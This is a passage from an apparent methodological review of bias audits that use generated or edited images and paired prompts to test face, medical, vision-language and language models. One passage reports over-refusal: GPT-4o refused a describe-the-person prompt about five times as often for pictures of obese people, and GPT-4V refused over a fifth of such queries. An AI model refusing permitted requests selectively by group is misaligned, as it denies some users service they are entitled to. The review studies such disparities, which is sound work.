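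The earrings are a more serious problem, because they affect the main conclusion about skin colour. A classifier may treat earrings as a sign of a woman, which would make the dark-skinned women easier to classify. Suppose its error rate without earrings is 4 points higher for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned women, and earrings lower the error rate by 8 points. If half the dark-skinned women and none of the light-skinned women wear earrings, the observed difference is 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 0 points. No rater had answered a question about earrings, so the regression could not correct for them.

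Nobody measured how many faces had earrings or how the classifiers responded to them, so the distortion could be trivial or large. The result for women's hair length is less vulnerable to this problem because the short-haired and longer-haired versions of a dark-skinned woman would presumably both have earrings, so the earrings' effect would largely cancel out.

Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that an auditor who discovers such a feature can collect human ratings of it, add it to the regression and orthogonalise against it. They noticed the earrings after the raters had finished.

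### Face recognition

A face recognition system decides whether two pictures show the same person. This is hard to test with generated faces because they don't depict real people, so there is no recorded identity to check the system's answer against. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) had human raters judge whether the faces showed the same person.

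They generated 1,000 random faces with EG3D, a GAN that can rotate a head in three dimensions, and chose 100 that were realistic and clearly different from each other. They made six versions of each face, one male and one female for each of three races (Black, White and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of these 600 faces, which brought the total to 10,200 pictures. They paired each face with its own variations to get 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person, and with variations of three other faces of the same race and gender to get 36,000 pairs meant to show different people.

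Nine raters judged each pair on a scale from "likely same" to "likely different". Liang and colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. They counted a pair as the same person if the average was at most 0.3, where 0 means the same person. If turning the head accidentally produced a different-looking person, the raters could notice, and the recognition system's failure to match the two pictures would not count as an error. These judgements and the ratings of single pictures add up to 555,000 answers.

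Liang and colleagues tested three publicly available face recognition models trained on different photographs. They plotted how often each model failed to match two pictures of the same person against how often it matched pictures of two different people. All three models made the fewest errors on White faces, but the pattern of errors depended on what differed between the two pictures in a pair.

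| What varied | Differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Pose | Large differences by race in all three models; one did much worse on Black women |
| Lighting | Mostly small; one model did worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | All three models did best on White men |
| Age | All three models did worst on Black men |

Differences between men and women were less consistent than differences by race.

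Hair might have misled both the raters and the models, because pictures made from one starting face often have nearly identical hairstyles. Liang and colleagues repeated the test with the hair removed and found similar trends. Hairstyle also matters in real photographs, and *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) lists it among the main reasons recognition systems are less accurate for women.

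Liang and colleagues were less able to rule out bias in their raters. People tend to recognise faces from their own group better than faces from other groups, and they could not ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world. Raters who find Black faces hard to tell apart would miss some of the pairs in which the generator had changed the person. The answers looked similar across groups, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because there was no true identity to check them against.

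A generator may also make the faces of some groups too similar. A recognition system would then confuse those faces more often, and the audit would count this as bias in the system. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested this by comparing generated faces with real ones. The study used 4,991 generated people from 18 ancestry groups and eight recognition systems, including a commercial one used in forensic practice.

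The groups hardly differed on generated passport photographs. On simulated security-camera pictures, the systems wrongly matched South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces two to three times as often as average, and European faces almost never. In two sets of real photographs, White faces again had by far the lowest false match rate, at 13 to 17 percent of the average.

However, the generator contributed to the differences. With one generator, 70 percent of the West African candidates were discarded because they were too similar to another face, against 26 percent of the Northern European ones. A face recognition model made that selection, so its bias could have inflated the gap. But Geradts compared the generated groups with real ones and found that the excess similarity was about twice as large for the non-White groups as for the White ones. A second generator roughly halved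 the differences between groups in how far the systems over- or understated the strength of a match. Geradts concludes that generated faces reveal the direction of a bias but not its exact size. Liang and colleagues used a single generator, so the same caution applies to their results.

### Physicians as readers of generated images

In all these experiments, the auditor chose an attribute in advance. Medical researchers have also used a generator to search for changes that alter a classifier's output, then asked physicians what had changed. This is useful when nobody knows which attributes to test.

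*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments at Google on classifiers for eight prediction tasks, using chest X-rays and photographs of the eye and the retina. The image generator, StylEx, learns to reproduce the images while preserving the classifier's predictions. The researchers raised and lowered each of the generator's internal settings and selected those that most often changed the prediction by more than 0.15. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then looked at images with one setting increased or decreased.

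Some of the changes were signs doctors already use, such as an enlarged heart, but others were more surprising. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. It also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier had learned to use eyeliner as a stand-in for sex. The predicted probability that a chest X-ray was abnormal changed with the image's exposure. The panel suggested that sicker patients more often have X-rays taken in bed with portable machines, whose exposure varies more.

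Lang and colleagues stress that their method generates hypotheses and was not designed to establish causes. They measured the classifier's response to each setting directly, but naming what a setting changes is less certain. A setting that thickens eyeliner may also change the eyelid, and a physician who describes only the eyeliner will attribute the whole response to it. The experts sometimes saw a change clearly but could not describe or explain it. *TACE* (2024), which proposes a method for medical images with tumours, also reports that StylEx often makes unintended changes to the shape of the organ itself.

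In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes, including two from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained generators to turn a photograph of a skin lesion into two versions, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. Because both versions were edited, the comparison was more controlled than one between an original photograph and an edited copy.

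Two dermatologists removed pictures with visible artefacts. They then compared the remaining pairs independently, without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant or which classifier a pair came from. For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. DeGrave and colleagues then grouped these descriptions into a list of attributes, to which the dermatologists could still add new ones.

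Every classifier responded to darker pigmentation in the lesion, a difference dermatologists noted in most image pairs. All but one classifier treated darker pigmentation as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The other treated it as a sign of a benign lesion, on a type of image absent from its training data. The classifiers also responded to features of the surrounding skin, such as hair, brown spots and a pink tint. The tint made one classifier's predictions more benign and another's more malignant.

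DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the pink tint without a generator. They shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs by a fixed formula and recorded each classifier's output. The predictions moved in the directions the dermatologists' answers had suggested, by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is better evidence than the generated pairs alone, because the formula changes only colour. No such formula exists for most of the other attributes, such as an irregular pigment pattern.

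The dermatologists also often noted darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions. This could mean that the classifiers associate dark skin with cancer, or that they respond to dim lighting. The generators may have mixed skin tone and lighting, and the pictures could not show which explanation was correct.

### What raters catch and miss

Raters are good at noticing failed edits, such as a face that was meant to look like a woman's but still looks like a man's, or one that looks fake. They can also be more reliable than software at labelling ordinary features. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) combined two commercial services to detect facial hair, and correctly labelled 81 of 100 clean-shaven White men but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African-American men. If Balakrishnan and colleagues had used these labels in their regression, they would have recorded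 many nonexistent beards, mostly on dark-skinned men.

Whether raters notice an unexpected change depends on what the auditor asks. Balakrishnan and colleagues' raters saw one picture at a time and answered one fixed question about it, so they could not report an unexpected change such as an earring. The dermatologists saw both versions side by side and could write down anything. Free descriptions take more time, and a dermatologist needed about half an hour for twenty pairs.

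Even careful raters cannot report changes too small to see, but a classifier may respond to them. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention adversarial examples, which are pictures altered in ways that people barely notice but that change a classifier's answer. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with counting how often dermatologists mention an attribute, which is that a subtle change with a large effect on the classifier may rank below an obvious change that has little effect.

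In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, ophthalmologists and AI researchers judged retinal images edited with diffusion models to be realistic. Realism ratings do not test whether an edit changed only what it should, because a realistic retina can still differ from the original in more than the disease.

Judgements of realism can also reflect what raters expect people to look like. Liang and colleagues discarded faces that raters found uncanny, and they list typically female hairstyles on men among the four main reasons for high uncanniness scores. A generator can supply the long-haired men missing from photograph collections, but a realism filter may remove them again. An auditor can check for this by counting the discarded faces separately for each combination of gender and hair length.

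Some changes are visible only in averages. *SteerFace* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce bias in generated faces, compares the average face in several synthetic collections with the average real face and finds clear differences, for example in colour tone. If a generator made male faces slightly warmer in tone than female ones, each picture could look normal to a rater, and the auditor would have to compare the average colour of the two groups to find the difference.

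## Audits of vision-language models with generated images

A vision-language model can describe a picture, answer questions about it or find pictures that match a caption, so auditors can test it in many more ways than they could test a smile classifier. But they need pictures of people in realistic settings, sometimes more than raters could check one by one. Some auditors generate whole scenes, while others repaint only the person in a generated scene or edit only the face in a real photograph.

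### Whole scenes from captions

SocialCounterfactuals is the largest collection of generated scenes. Howard and colleagues made it with Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model, and the map-copying method of Hertz and colleagues. Their captions cover 260 occupations and vary two attributes at a time, chosen from race, gender and a physical characteristic (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed). For example, a set of construction workers that varies race and gender contains twelve pictures, one for each combination of six races and two genders.

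They generated 312,000 candidate sets and applied three filters:

| Stage | Sets remaining | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 312,000 | |
| Similarity to the caption and to each other | 21,359 | 93% |
| Sexual or otherwise unsafe content | 21,116 | 1% |
| Recognisable attributes | 13,824 | 35% |

The first and last filters rely on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. A set that varies race and gender passed the last filter if CLIP recognised the gender in all twelve pictures and the race in at least nine. Larger sets were harder to generate correctly. The filters kept 7.6 percent of the race-gender sets but 0.8 percent of the sets that vary race and physical characteristics, which contain thirty pictures each. The filters also eliminated 102 of the 260 occupations.

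Howard and colleagues labelled 1,200 race-gender pictures by hand before the last filter, and 90.8 percent showed the right occupation, race and gender. After the filter, 97.5 percent did. Before the last filter, the generator failed to produce a woman in 12 percent of the pictures meant to show Middle Eastern women, but it always produced a man when the caption specified a Middle Eastern man.

This check covers the correctness of individual pictures but does not establish specificity, which requires comparing the pictures within a set. For "football player", the generator drew American football for White, Black and Latino people, and soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people. The occupation still passed all three filters. A model that associates the word "football" with the American game will therefore appear biased toward White, Black and Latino players.

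### Searching for a doctor

Howard and colleagues used the pictures to test CLIP and five similar models. They gave each model a neutral caption, such as "a doctor", and looked at the pictures that matched it best. For race and gender, they took the top twelve, so an even result would include one picture from each of the twelve groups. They measured how far each group departed from this:

Skew = ln(group's share of the retrieved pictures ÷ group's even share)

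If three of the twelve pictures show Indian men, the skew for Indian men is ln 3, or about 1.1. The model's MaxSkew score for an occupation is the skew of the most over-represented group.

In a test on a fifth of the occupations, the average MaxSkew was 0.98 for the model FLAVA, 1.02 for CLIP and 1.40 for ALIP. Twelve pictures drawn at random from an evenly mixed pool would have an average MaxSkew of about 1.0, because some group nearly always comes up more than once. Chance is only a rough baseline, since pictures from the same set resemble each other and a model may retrieve them together. Still, the scores for CLIP and FLAVA are weak evidence of bias, while ALIP's score is stronger evidence.

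MaxSkew also doesn't show whether the same group is overrepresented each time. A signed measure of gender is more informative. It is zero when men and women appear equally often and positive when men appear more often. This measure was between 0.41 and 0.50 for SLIP, LaCLIP and OpenCLIP, close to zero for ALIP and FLAVA, and −0.12 for CLIP, which retrieved slightly more women.

### Hand-checked scenes

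Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested models that answer in text. They used a set of 200 pictures, called PAIRS, and checked every picture by hand. The set covers 50 scenarios, each shown with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. For each scenario, they generated one acceptable picture with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, then used its "variation" command to produce the other three.

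The scenarios are deliberately ambiguous. For example, Fraser and Kiritchenko showed four open models a person in hospital scrubs and asked whether the person was a doctor or a nurse. They scored the job mostly held by men as 1, the one mostly held by women as −1 and any other reply as 0. The average score was significantly higher for pictures of men in all four models. On questions about social status, such as whether the person was wealthy or poor, two of the four models gave white people a significant advantage. Race made no significant difference in any model on questions such as whether someone was a burglar or a home-owner.

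When the models wrote stories about the same pictures of a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four produced crime-related text about the Black man, three did so about the white man, two about the Black woman and none about the white woman. This was one of ten scenarios, and clear bias against Black people appeared in only three. Still, the result shows that a model can give an unbiased answer to a direct question and then use a stereotype when it writes freely.

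Fraser and Kiritchenko accepted small differences in the background if a human observer would consider them irrelevant. They concede that these differences might affect a model, but argue that a model whose bias grows because of them has a problem anyway. That is true, but reacting to a slightly different corridor is a different fault from reacting to gender. With twenty occupation scenarios, a few accidental differences may not cancel out. Asking each question three times doesn't help, because the picture stays the same. Any such differences also carry over to other audits that reuse the collection, as *LVLM-Compress-Bench* (2025) does to test compressed models.

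### Fifty-seven million responses

The two groups then combined their methods in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024). They showed the SocialCounterfactuals pictures to five open models and collected 57 million responses to prompts such as a request for five keywords describing the person. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a smaller sample. Perspective, an automatic service, rated the toxicity of each response from 0 to 1.

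Their main measure, MaxToxicity, is the highest toxicity score in a set minus the lowest. It averaged between 0.10 and 0.20 in the open models for the keywords prompt and sets varying race and gender. Like the absolute differences in the salary example, this measure is above zero even if the attributes have no effect, because the models' answers vary at random. It also tends to rise with the number of pictures in a set, so scores for sets of thirty are not comparable with those for sets of twelve. But set size can't explain every difference, since LLaVA-13b averaged 0.12 on the race-gender sets of twelve and 0.20 on sets of ten that varied gender and physical characteristics.

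Which picture produced the most toxic response is better evidence because it shows which groups the bias is against. Black people accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the most extreme race-gender cases, although they appear in only a sixth of the pictures. Obese people accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the extreme cases in the pictures that vary gender and physical characteristics, although they appear in only a fifth of them.

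The models' ratings of job performance and suitability mostly showed no meaningful differences between groups. The exception was again obese people, whom the models rated lower.

Auditors who measure only the toxicity of a model's text can miss bias in its refusals. GPT-4o produced less toxic text than the open models, but refused the keywords prompt for 4 to 6 percent of the pictures of obese people, about five times its rate for other groups. A shorter first version of the study, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024), reports that GPT-4o's predecessor, GPT-4V, refused 23 percent of the queries showing obese men and 21 percent of those showing obese women, compared with at most 2 percent for people who were young, old or skinny.

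To find out where the toxicity came from, Howard and colleagues also tested the language models on which the five open models were built. These models take only text, so the prompt described the picture in words, such as "a picture of an obese male doctor". Each vision-language model's MaxToxicity scores correlated with those of its language model, with coefficients from 0.50 to 0.77. Flaws in the pictures cannot have affected the text-only scores, so the correlation suggests that part of the bias comes from the language model. But naming a person's body type is a more explicit cue than showing it, so the two tests may not measure exactly the same thing.

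### Repainting the person

In the collections described so far, the generator can change anything in the scene. Lui, Chia and colleagues, in *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, changed only the person. They generated pictures for five occupations, used a segmentation model to outline the person, and had a diffusion model repaint ("inpaint") the outlined area four times, as a Black, Caucasian, East Asian and Indian person. They considered starting from real photographs but found that inpainting generally works better on synthetic images.

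Lui and colleagues then ran a race classifier, FairFace, on each set and kept only those in which it assigned all four people to the intended group. From these they sampled 1,200 sets per occupation, or 24,000 pictures in total. Crowdworkers reviewed 4,000 of them. They saw no obvious quality problem in 85.1 percent of cases and agreed with the intended race in 91.0 percent.

FLAVA and three versions of CLIP had to choose the right occupation from a list. When the alternatives were easy to tell apart, such as "chef" and "server", they were right more than 90 percent of the time and performed almost equally well on the four groups. With closely related jobs, their accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower for Black people than for Caucasians and 3.2 points lower for each of the other two groups. The wrong answer was often a lower-ranking job. Two of the CLIP models labelled Black chefs as line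 cooks about twice as often as Caucasian chefs, and Black doctors were more likely to be labelled as physician assistants.

The outline includes clothes as well as skin, so the repainting could change a chef's jacket along with the chef's race. Lui and colleagues examined a sample of sets in which a model had classified only the Caucasian version correctly. Most of the misclassified pictures looked similar to the Caucasian version, so changes in clothing probably don't explain the whole gap.

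They found that the repainting sometimes changed the person's apparent gender. If this happened more often for one race, a model that links pilots with men might appear racially biased. They therefore generated a smaller collection with the gender stated in every prompt, and the four models ranked in the same order on the fairness measure. That measure is based on how much the probability of the correct answer varies within a set, in any direction. The unchanged order supports the comparison between models, but it gives little evidence of whether the 6.1-point gap would have stayed the same size.

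### Editing faces in real photographs

Chen and colleagues restricted the changes further, to the face. Their collection of edited portraits, FOCUS, has 480 pictures made from 48 photographs of CEOs, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers.

They used face-detection software to compare versions of the same photograph, which differed much more inside the face (0.141 on average) than outside it (0.022). This confirms that the editor mostly left the background alone, but it doesn't separate intended changes to the face from unintended ones, such as an added smile or ten extra years of age. They also had GPT-4o name the race and gender of the people in a subset of the pictures. It matched the intended gender every time and the intended race in 97.9 percent of cases, though human raters might have judged some faces differently.

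To check for unintended changes in expression, Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model label each face as smiling, neutral or serious. They counted a version as having drifted if its label differed from the most common one for that photograph, as it did for the 12.1 percent mentioned earlier. They then removed these versions and repeated a test in which the target systems chose the person they would feel more comfortable approaching. The groups ranked in nearly the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.94, which is good evidence that changed expressions did not drive the results of that test. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the salary tests this way, and the three labels are too coarse to detect small changes such as a slightly warmer smile.

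Editing only the face can also leave a man's face on a body that still looks like a woman's. Chen and colleagues compared versions in which the new face matched the gender in the original photograph with versions in which it did not. The gender gaps in salary and education were both about a third larger when face and body did not match. Because a gap remained even when face and body matched, they conclude that the mismatch is not the main cause.

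That conclusion is weaker than it looks because, when only the matching versions remain, all the men come from photographs of men and all the women from photographs of women. The comparison is no longer between two versions of one photograph, so differences in clothing, pose or background could account for the remaining gap.

### Three tasks

Chen and colleagues used the pictures in a benchmark, REFLECT, which has three kinds of question. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2, but DeepSeek-VL2's answers were too repetitive to be very useful.

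| Task | What the model does | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Chooses between two versions of one photograph | Men chosen for higher income, women as more comfortable to approach | For income, white men often chosen and Black women rarely |
| Multiple choice | Picks a salary bracket or education level for one picture | Higher salaries for men; education varies by model | Lower salaries for most non-white groups |
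| Salary recommendation | Names a salary from a picture, job title and biography | No significant overall gap | Significant overall gap in Llama only |

In the forced-choice task, Chen and colleagues showed each model every pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept a comparison only if the model chose the same person both times. They discarded 19.2 percent of the comparisons, mostly because the model had refused to answer. They discarded 13 percent for income and 9 percent for education, but 35 percent for the question about whom to approach. Men and women were equally represented among the remaining comparisons, but for the approach question, the share of comparisons kept differed by about 11 percent between races, so the results by race cover a somewhat selective group of pairs.

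The win rates were often extreme. When Chen and colleagues repeated the income question with randomly sampled answers, the gender win rate was 98.6 percent, where 50 percent means no preference. A win rate measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong. The model has to choose one person even when it rates both almost equally likely to be rich, so a slight leaning in the same direction each time produces a win rate near 100 percent.

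The result also depends on the wording of the prompt, which instructs the model to estimate "how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that has learned the stereotype and follows the instruction will reproduce it. The result therefore partly measures what the model has learned about prejudice, and it does not establish that the model would pay women less.

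The multiple-choice questions contain no such instruction. Chen and colleagues report mean gaps for four models, all of which assigned men to higher salary brackets on average. But when the researchers resampled the photographs to account for their small number, the gender gap was distinguishable from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the race gap in four.

They put more weight on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the answers for one group differ from those for everyone. It was above zero in all eight combinations, but it cannot be negative, so random variation alone keeps it above zero. Random variation is not negligible here, since about 18 percent of the salary answers changed when Chen and colleagues flipped the pictures from left to right.

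Salary recommendation is the task closest to an actual decision. With all six occupations combined, gender had no statistically significant effect in Llama, GPT-5 or Gemini, the three models reported. When each occupation was tested separately, gender had a significant effect in three of eighteen tests, for cooks in Llama and for cooks and lawyers in Gemini. Race had a significant overall effect in Llama (p < 0.001), a borderline one in GPT-5 (p = 0.055) and no significant effect in Gemini (p = 0.47).

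Even these tests probably overstate the certainty, because they treat each combination of photograph and biography as independent, although fifty biographies share every photograph.

A small pilot gives another reason for caution about the gender results. Chen and colleagues made men's, women's and androgynous versions of twelve photographs under stricter rules that barred changes to hairstyle, make-up, facial hair or accessories. The gap in salary brackets between men and women was no longer reliably different from zero. With about 35 usable pictures per group, this could be chance, but it would also fit with the main collection's gender gap depending partly on hair.

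### Generated scenes or real photographs

Generating the whole scene gives the auditor more choice. Howard and colleagues could produce thousands of sets covering 158 occupations, and Fraser and Kiritchenko could generate a person in a ski mask who might be a skier or a robber. Chen and colleagues had to find suitable photographs and ended up with eight per occupation. But generating the whole scene also creates more opportunities for unintended changes, and the pictures may differ from the photographs that people upload.

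Howard and colleagues answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection by arguing that they designed their pictures so that only visible signs of race would change. The football players show that the design did not always succeed.

A few checks suggest that the results carry over to real photographs. Howard and colleagues repeated the toxicity test on PATA, a collection of 4,934 photographs, and all five open models again produced the most toxic text about Black people. The photographs do not come in matched sets, so differences in their backgrounds may have contributed to this result. In the original study, Howard and colleagues trained CLIP on their generated pictures to reduce its bias. Its average MaxSkew also fell on two collections of real photographs, from 0.32 to 0.28 on PATA and from 0.27 to 0.22 on the other.

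Unedited real photographs can exaggerate a bias. Chen and colleagues asked Gemini the same multiple-choice questions about an existing photo collection in which clothes and settings vary freely. The answers about Black people diverged from the average about five times as much as in FOCUS for salary, but only half as much for education. The two collections also show different people, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the settings.

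### Changing the pictures

An audit that measures a property of the target system should give similar results with a different set of pictures. Two of these audits allow such a comparison. In *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) ran the search test on an earlier collection, made with the same generator but selected differently. SLIP mostly retrieved men when asked for a doctor from either collection, but they were white men in the first and Indian men in the second. Its gender bias was smallest for Middle Eastern people in the first collection and largest for them in the second. The test retrieved only twelve pictures per occupation, so such details depend heavily on which pictures are in the pool.

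Chen and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice questions with images from a second editor, OpenAI's gpt-5-image, which they used to remake the ten versions of two photographs per occupation. The table shows how often images from the two editors put the same group ahead, excluding ties. Each figure covers all six occupations.

| Model | Question | Agreement on gender | Agreement on race |
|---|---|---|---|
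| GPT-5 | Salary | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | Education | 67% | 75% |
| Gemini | Salary | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini | Education | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen | Salary | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen | Education | 100% | 100% |

Several of these results show no more agreement than the 50% expected by chance, so they give no sign that the direction of the gap survives a change of editor. Chen and colleagues describe the broader pattern as preserved, since both editors produced gaps that varied by model and occupation. They call the check initial evidence, which seems fair for twelve photographs. Many of the gaps were small enough for a minor difference in editing to reverse them. A second run of the first editor might also have produced different results from its first run, so the change of editor may not explain all the disagreement.

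The broader findings are better supported. When models had to choose between two answers, they associated men with better-paid or higher-status work in both Midjourney's scenes and Nano Banana Pro's edited faces. Results were less favourable for Black people in all four collections, though not for every model or question. A quirk of one generator cannot explain these patterns, but a quirk shared by the generators might, because image generators learn from overlapping sets of web images.

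## Audits of language models and AI judges with generated test cases

An auditor can change one word in a language model's prompt and leave every other character the same, whereas no image editor can isolate a change to a picture this precisely. For example, the auditor can fill the blank in "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics" with "Black", "Asian" or "White". But the three sentences are not equally ordinary English, and that difference may affect the model's output.

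Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, filled templates like this one with adjectives for six racial groups and had language models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. For each group they calculated

gap = share of the group's positive or neutral sentences that the model calls negative − average of that share over all groups.

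On one set of templates, the gap for White-associated sentences was significantly above zero in most models. The gap also appeared when the researchers prompted the models instead of training them for the task. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the models were prejudiced against White people.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt this. American writers often mention race when a person is not White and leave it out when the person is, a habit that linguists study as markedness. For example, "Black president" is a more common phrase than "White president". The models may misread a sentence about a "White cartoonist" because the wording is unusual.

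They did not test this explanation directly, and it does not account for the similar gap often found in sentences about African Americans, a group that writers do mention by name. Part of the pattern could therefore be ordinary prejudice. The problem also seems to be shrinking. The spread between the highest and lowest group averaged 0.207 in Llama-2-13B and 0.020 in the newer Llama-3-8B. An auditor who still wants to use a template can add a version with no adjective. If "a cartoonist" and "a White cartoonist" get different results, stating the race has an effect of its own.

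### Rewriting whole texts

Another way around the problem is to have a language model rewrite something a person wrote. Fryer and colleagues did this in 2022 to test a classifier of toxic comments, and their examples show what word lists miss. One commenter wanted to hear from "JPFO" and later explained that this stands for Jews for the Preservation of Firearms. A list that replaces "Jews" would leave the abbreviation in place, but the language model replaced both the abbreviation and the full name with the National Rifle Association.

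In another comment, the writer wondered whether a politician was under the influence of the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. The rewrite is a question about Democrats, Republicans and the Supreme Court. It removes every reference to Islam, including indirect ones, but also turns a suspicion about foreign powers into a remark about domestic politics.

Fryer and colleagues accepted changes of this size. Their raters judged whether a rewrite was fluent, whether it still referred to the group openly or indirectly, and whether it deserved the same label as the original. They also scored its similarity in meaning to the original from 0 to 4, and a rewrite needed at least a 2 to be accepted. A rewrite that only removed the reference got a 4, while one that moved to another topic could get a 2.

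This suits their purpose of finding harmless comments that the classifier wrongly labels toxic. If both versions are harmless, flagging either one is a mistake, whatever the cause. To conclude that the mention of Islam caused the mistake, an auditor would need a rewrite that changes less of the comment.

### From stereotypes to prompt pairs

Later generators write the test prompts from scratch. CAFFE, a testing framework that Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, starts from CrowS-Pairs, an existing collection of 1,508 sentence pairs about stereotypes. One pair states that gay men, or straight men, are emotionally fragile. GPT-4o mini reduces each pair to a triple consisting of a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group, here

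⟨emotional sensitivity, gay men, straight men⟩.

Two of the researchers then checked all the triples in five one-hour meetings, which works out at about twelve seconds each.

The tester next chooses an intent, such as asking a question or requesting a recommendation, and GPT-4o mini turns the triple into pairs of prompts with that intent. One pair consists of a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and the same question about straight men. The researchers chose to generate twelve pairs per triple and intent after measuring how much new vocabulary each additional prompt contributed and finding that further prompts mostly repeated earlier wording. With four intents, this gives 72,384 pairs.

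The tester submits both prompts to the target system, and CAFFE compares the two answers with a similarity score. If the score is below a threshold, the pair counts as a "fairness bug". On a sample of 10,858 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9, the failure rate was 75 percent for GPT-4o mini, 88 percent for Mistral-7B and 93 percent for Llama-2-7B.

These rates are weak evidence of unfairness. Parziale and colleagues tried three similarity measures and kept the one that flagged the most pairs, latent semantic analysis. It compares texts by their words and by which words tend to occur together. A measure based on the language model BERT flagged at most 6.3 percent of GPT-4o mini's answers. Parziale and colleagues also report no baseline from asking the same question twice, so it is unclear how many pairs of answers would have "failed" with no change of group. Some answers should also differ between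 groups. A good answer about the experiences of gay men might discuss homophobia, which would be odd in an answer about straight men.

The comparison with an earlier framework, METAL, has a similar weakness. Llama-2's failure rate on toxicity detection was about 0.94 with CAFFE and 0.32 with METAL. Parziale and colleagues took METAL's figures from its publication instead of rerunning it, and the two frameworks use different prompts and compare answers differently. CAFFE's higher rate could come from a stricter way of comparing answers.

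The same group has since released a larger collection, *SCOPE* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026), with 120,640 pairs of prompts on 1,438 topics and 1,536 group labels. In a typical pair, one prompt reads "In your opinion, how does ease of employment affect men?" and the other asks the same about women. They report checking the triples by hand, but not the finished pairs. Their one trial used ten pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paired answers shared a general storyline but only a modest part of their vocabulary, and again nobody measured how much two answers to an identical prompt would share.

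### Advice to different people

The questions in CAFFE and SCOPE are about a group. A test can also vary the group the asker belongs to, and the same advice is usually appropriate whoever asks. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B. Each request began with a line such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", which had eight versions that varied age, gender and whether the person was born in the United States. The prompts also fixed the structure and approximate length of the answer.

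Neither model refused anyone. The researchers also counted cautious expressions such as "might" and "perhaps". GPT-4's average score was 0.73 for younger US-born men and 0.40 for older US-born women (p = 0.012), a difference of less than one word per answer. Llama's answers to older immigrant women were less positive in tone than its answers to younger immigrant men (p = 0.047).

The eight identities form 28 pairs, which gives 112 comparisons across two measures and two models. At the 5 percent level, chance alone would make five or six of these significant. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues list the eight largest gaps, three of which are significant, but did not correct for the number of comparisons. They rightly call the results exploratory. The study supports the claim that an audit of refusals alone could miss differences in tone, but it gives only weak evidence that these particular differences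 exist. The identity line is also a template, and its wording, such as "older male US-born professional", is not how most people introduce themselves.

### What a controlled pair requires

*Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) is a protocol for testing how language models treat social and regional groups in Iraq. It includes a checklist for writing paired prompts. The protocol has not produced results about models yet, but it is unusually explicit about what can go wrong in a pair.

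Two invented pairs of prompts show how the checklist works. In the first pair, each prompt is a request for a recommendation letter of about 100 words for a civil engineer with six years' experience, who comes from Basra in one prompt and Maysan in the other. In the second pair, each prompt is a request for a letter that treats the engineer "with the same depth and respect as anyone else", and the engineer comes from Basra in one prompt and Erbil in the other.

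| Requirement | Basra or Maysan | Basra or Erbil |
|---|---|---|
| Only one attribute changes | Met | Not met: Erbil is in the Kurdistan Region, so the engineer's likely ethnicity changes with the place |
| The request sets a length | Met | Not met |
| The prompt does not name what the auditor is measuring | Met | Not met: it asks for equal depth and respect |
| Each version sounds natural on its own | Met | Met |

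The third requirement is easy to overlook. A system that would otherwise write a warmer letter for one engineer may not do so if the prompt tells it not to, and the audit then misses the difference. To fix the first failure, the auditor can either choose another place or keep Erbil and describe the result as the combined effect of region and ethnicity.

Even the first pair does not isolate region completely. The texts differ only in a place name, but a model may associate the port of Basra with more money or better universities, and the auditor cannot control those associations.

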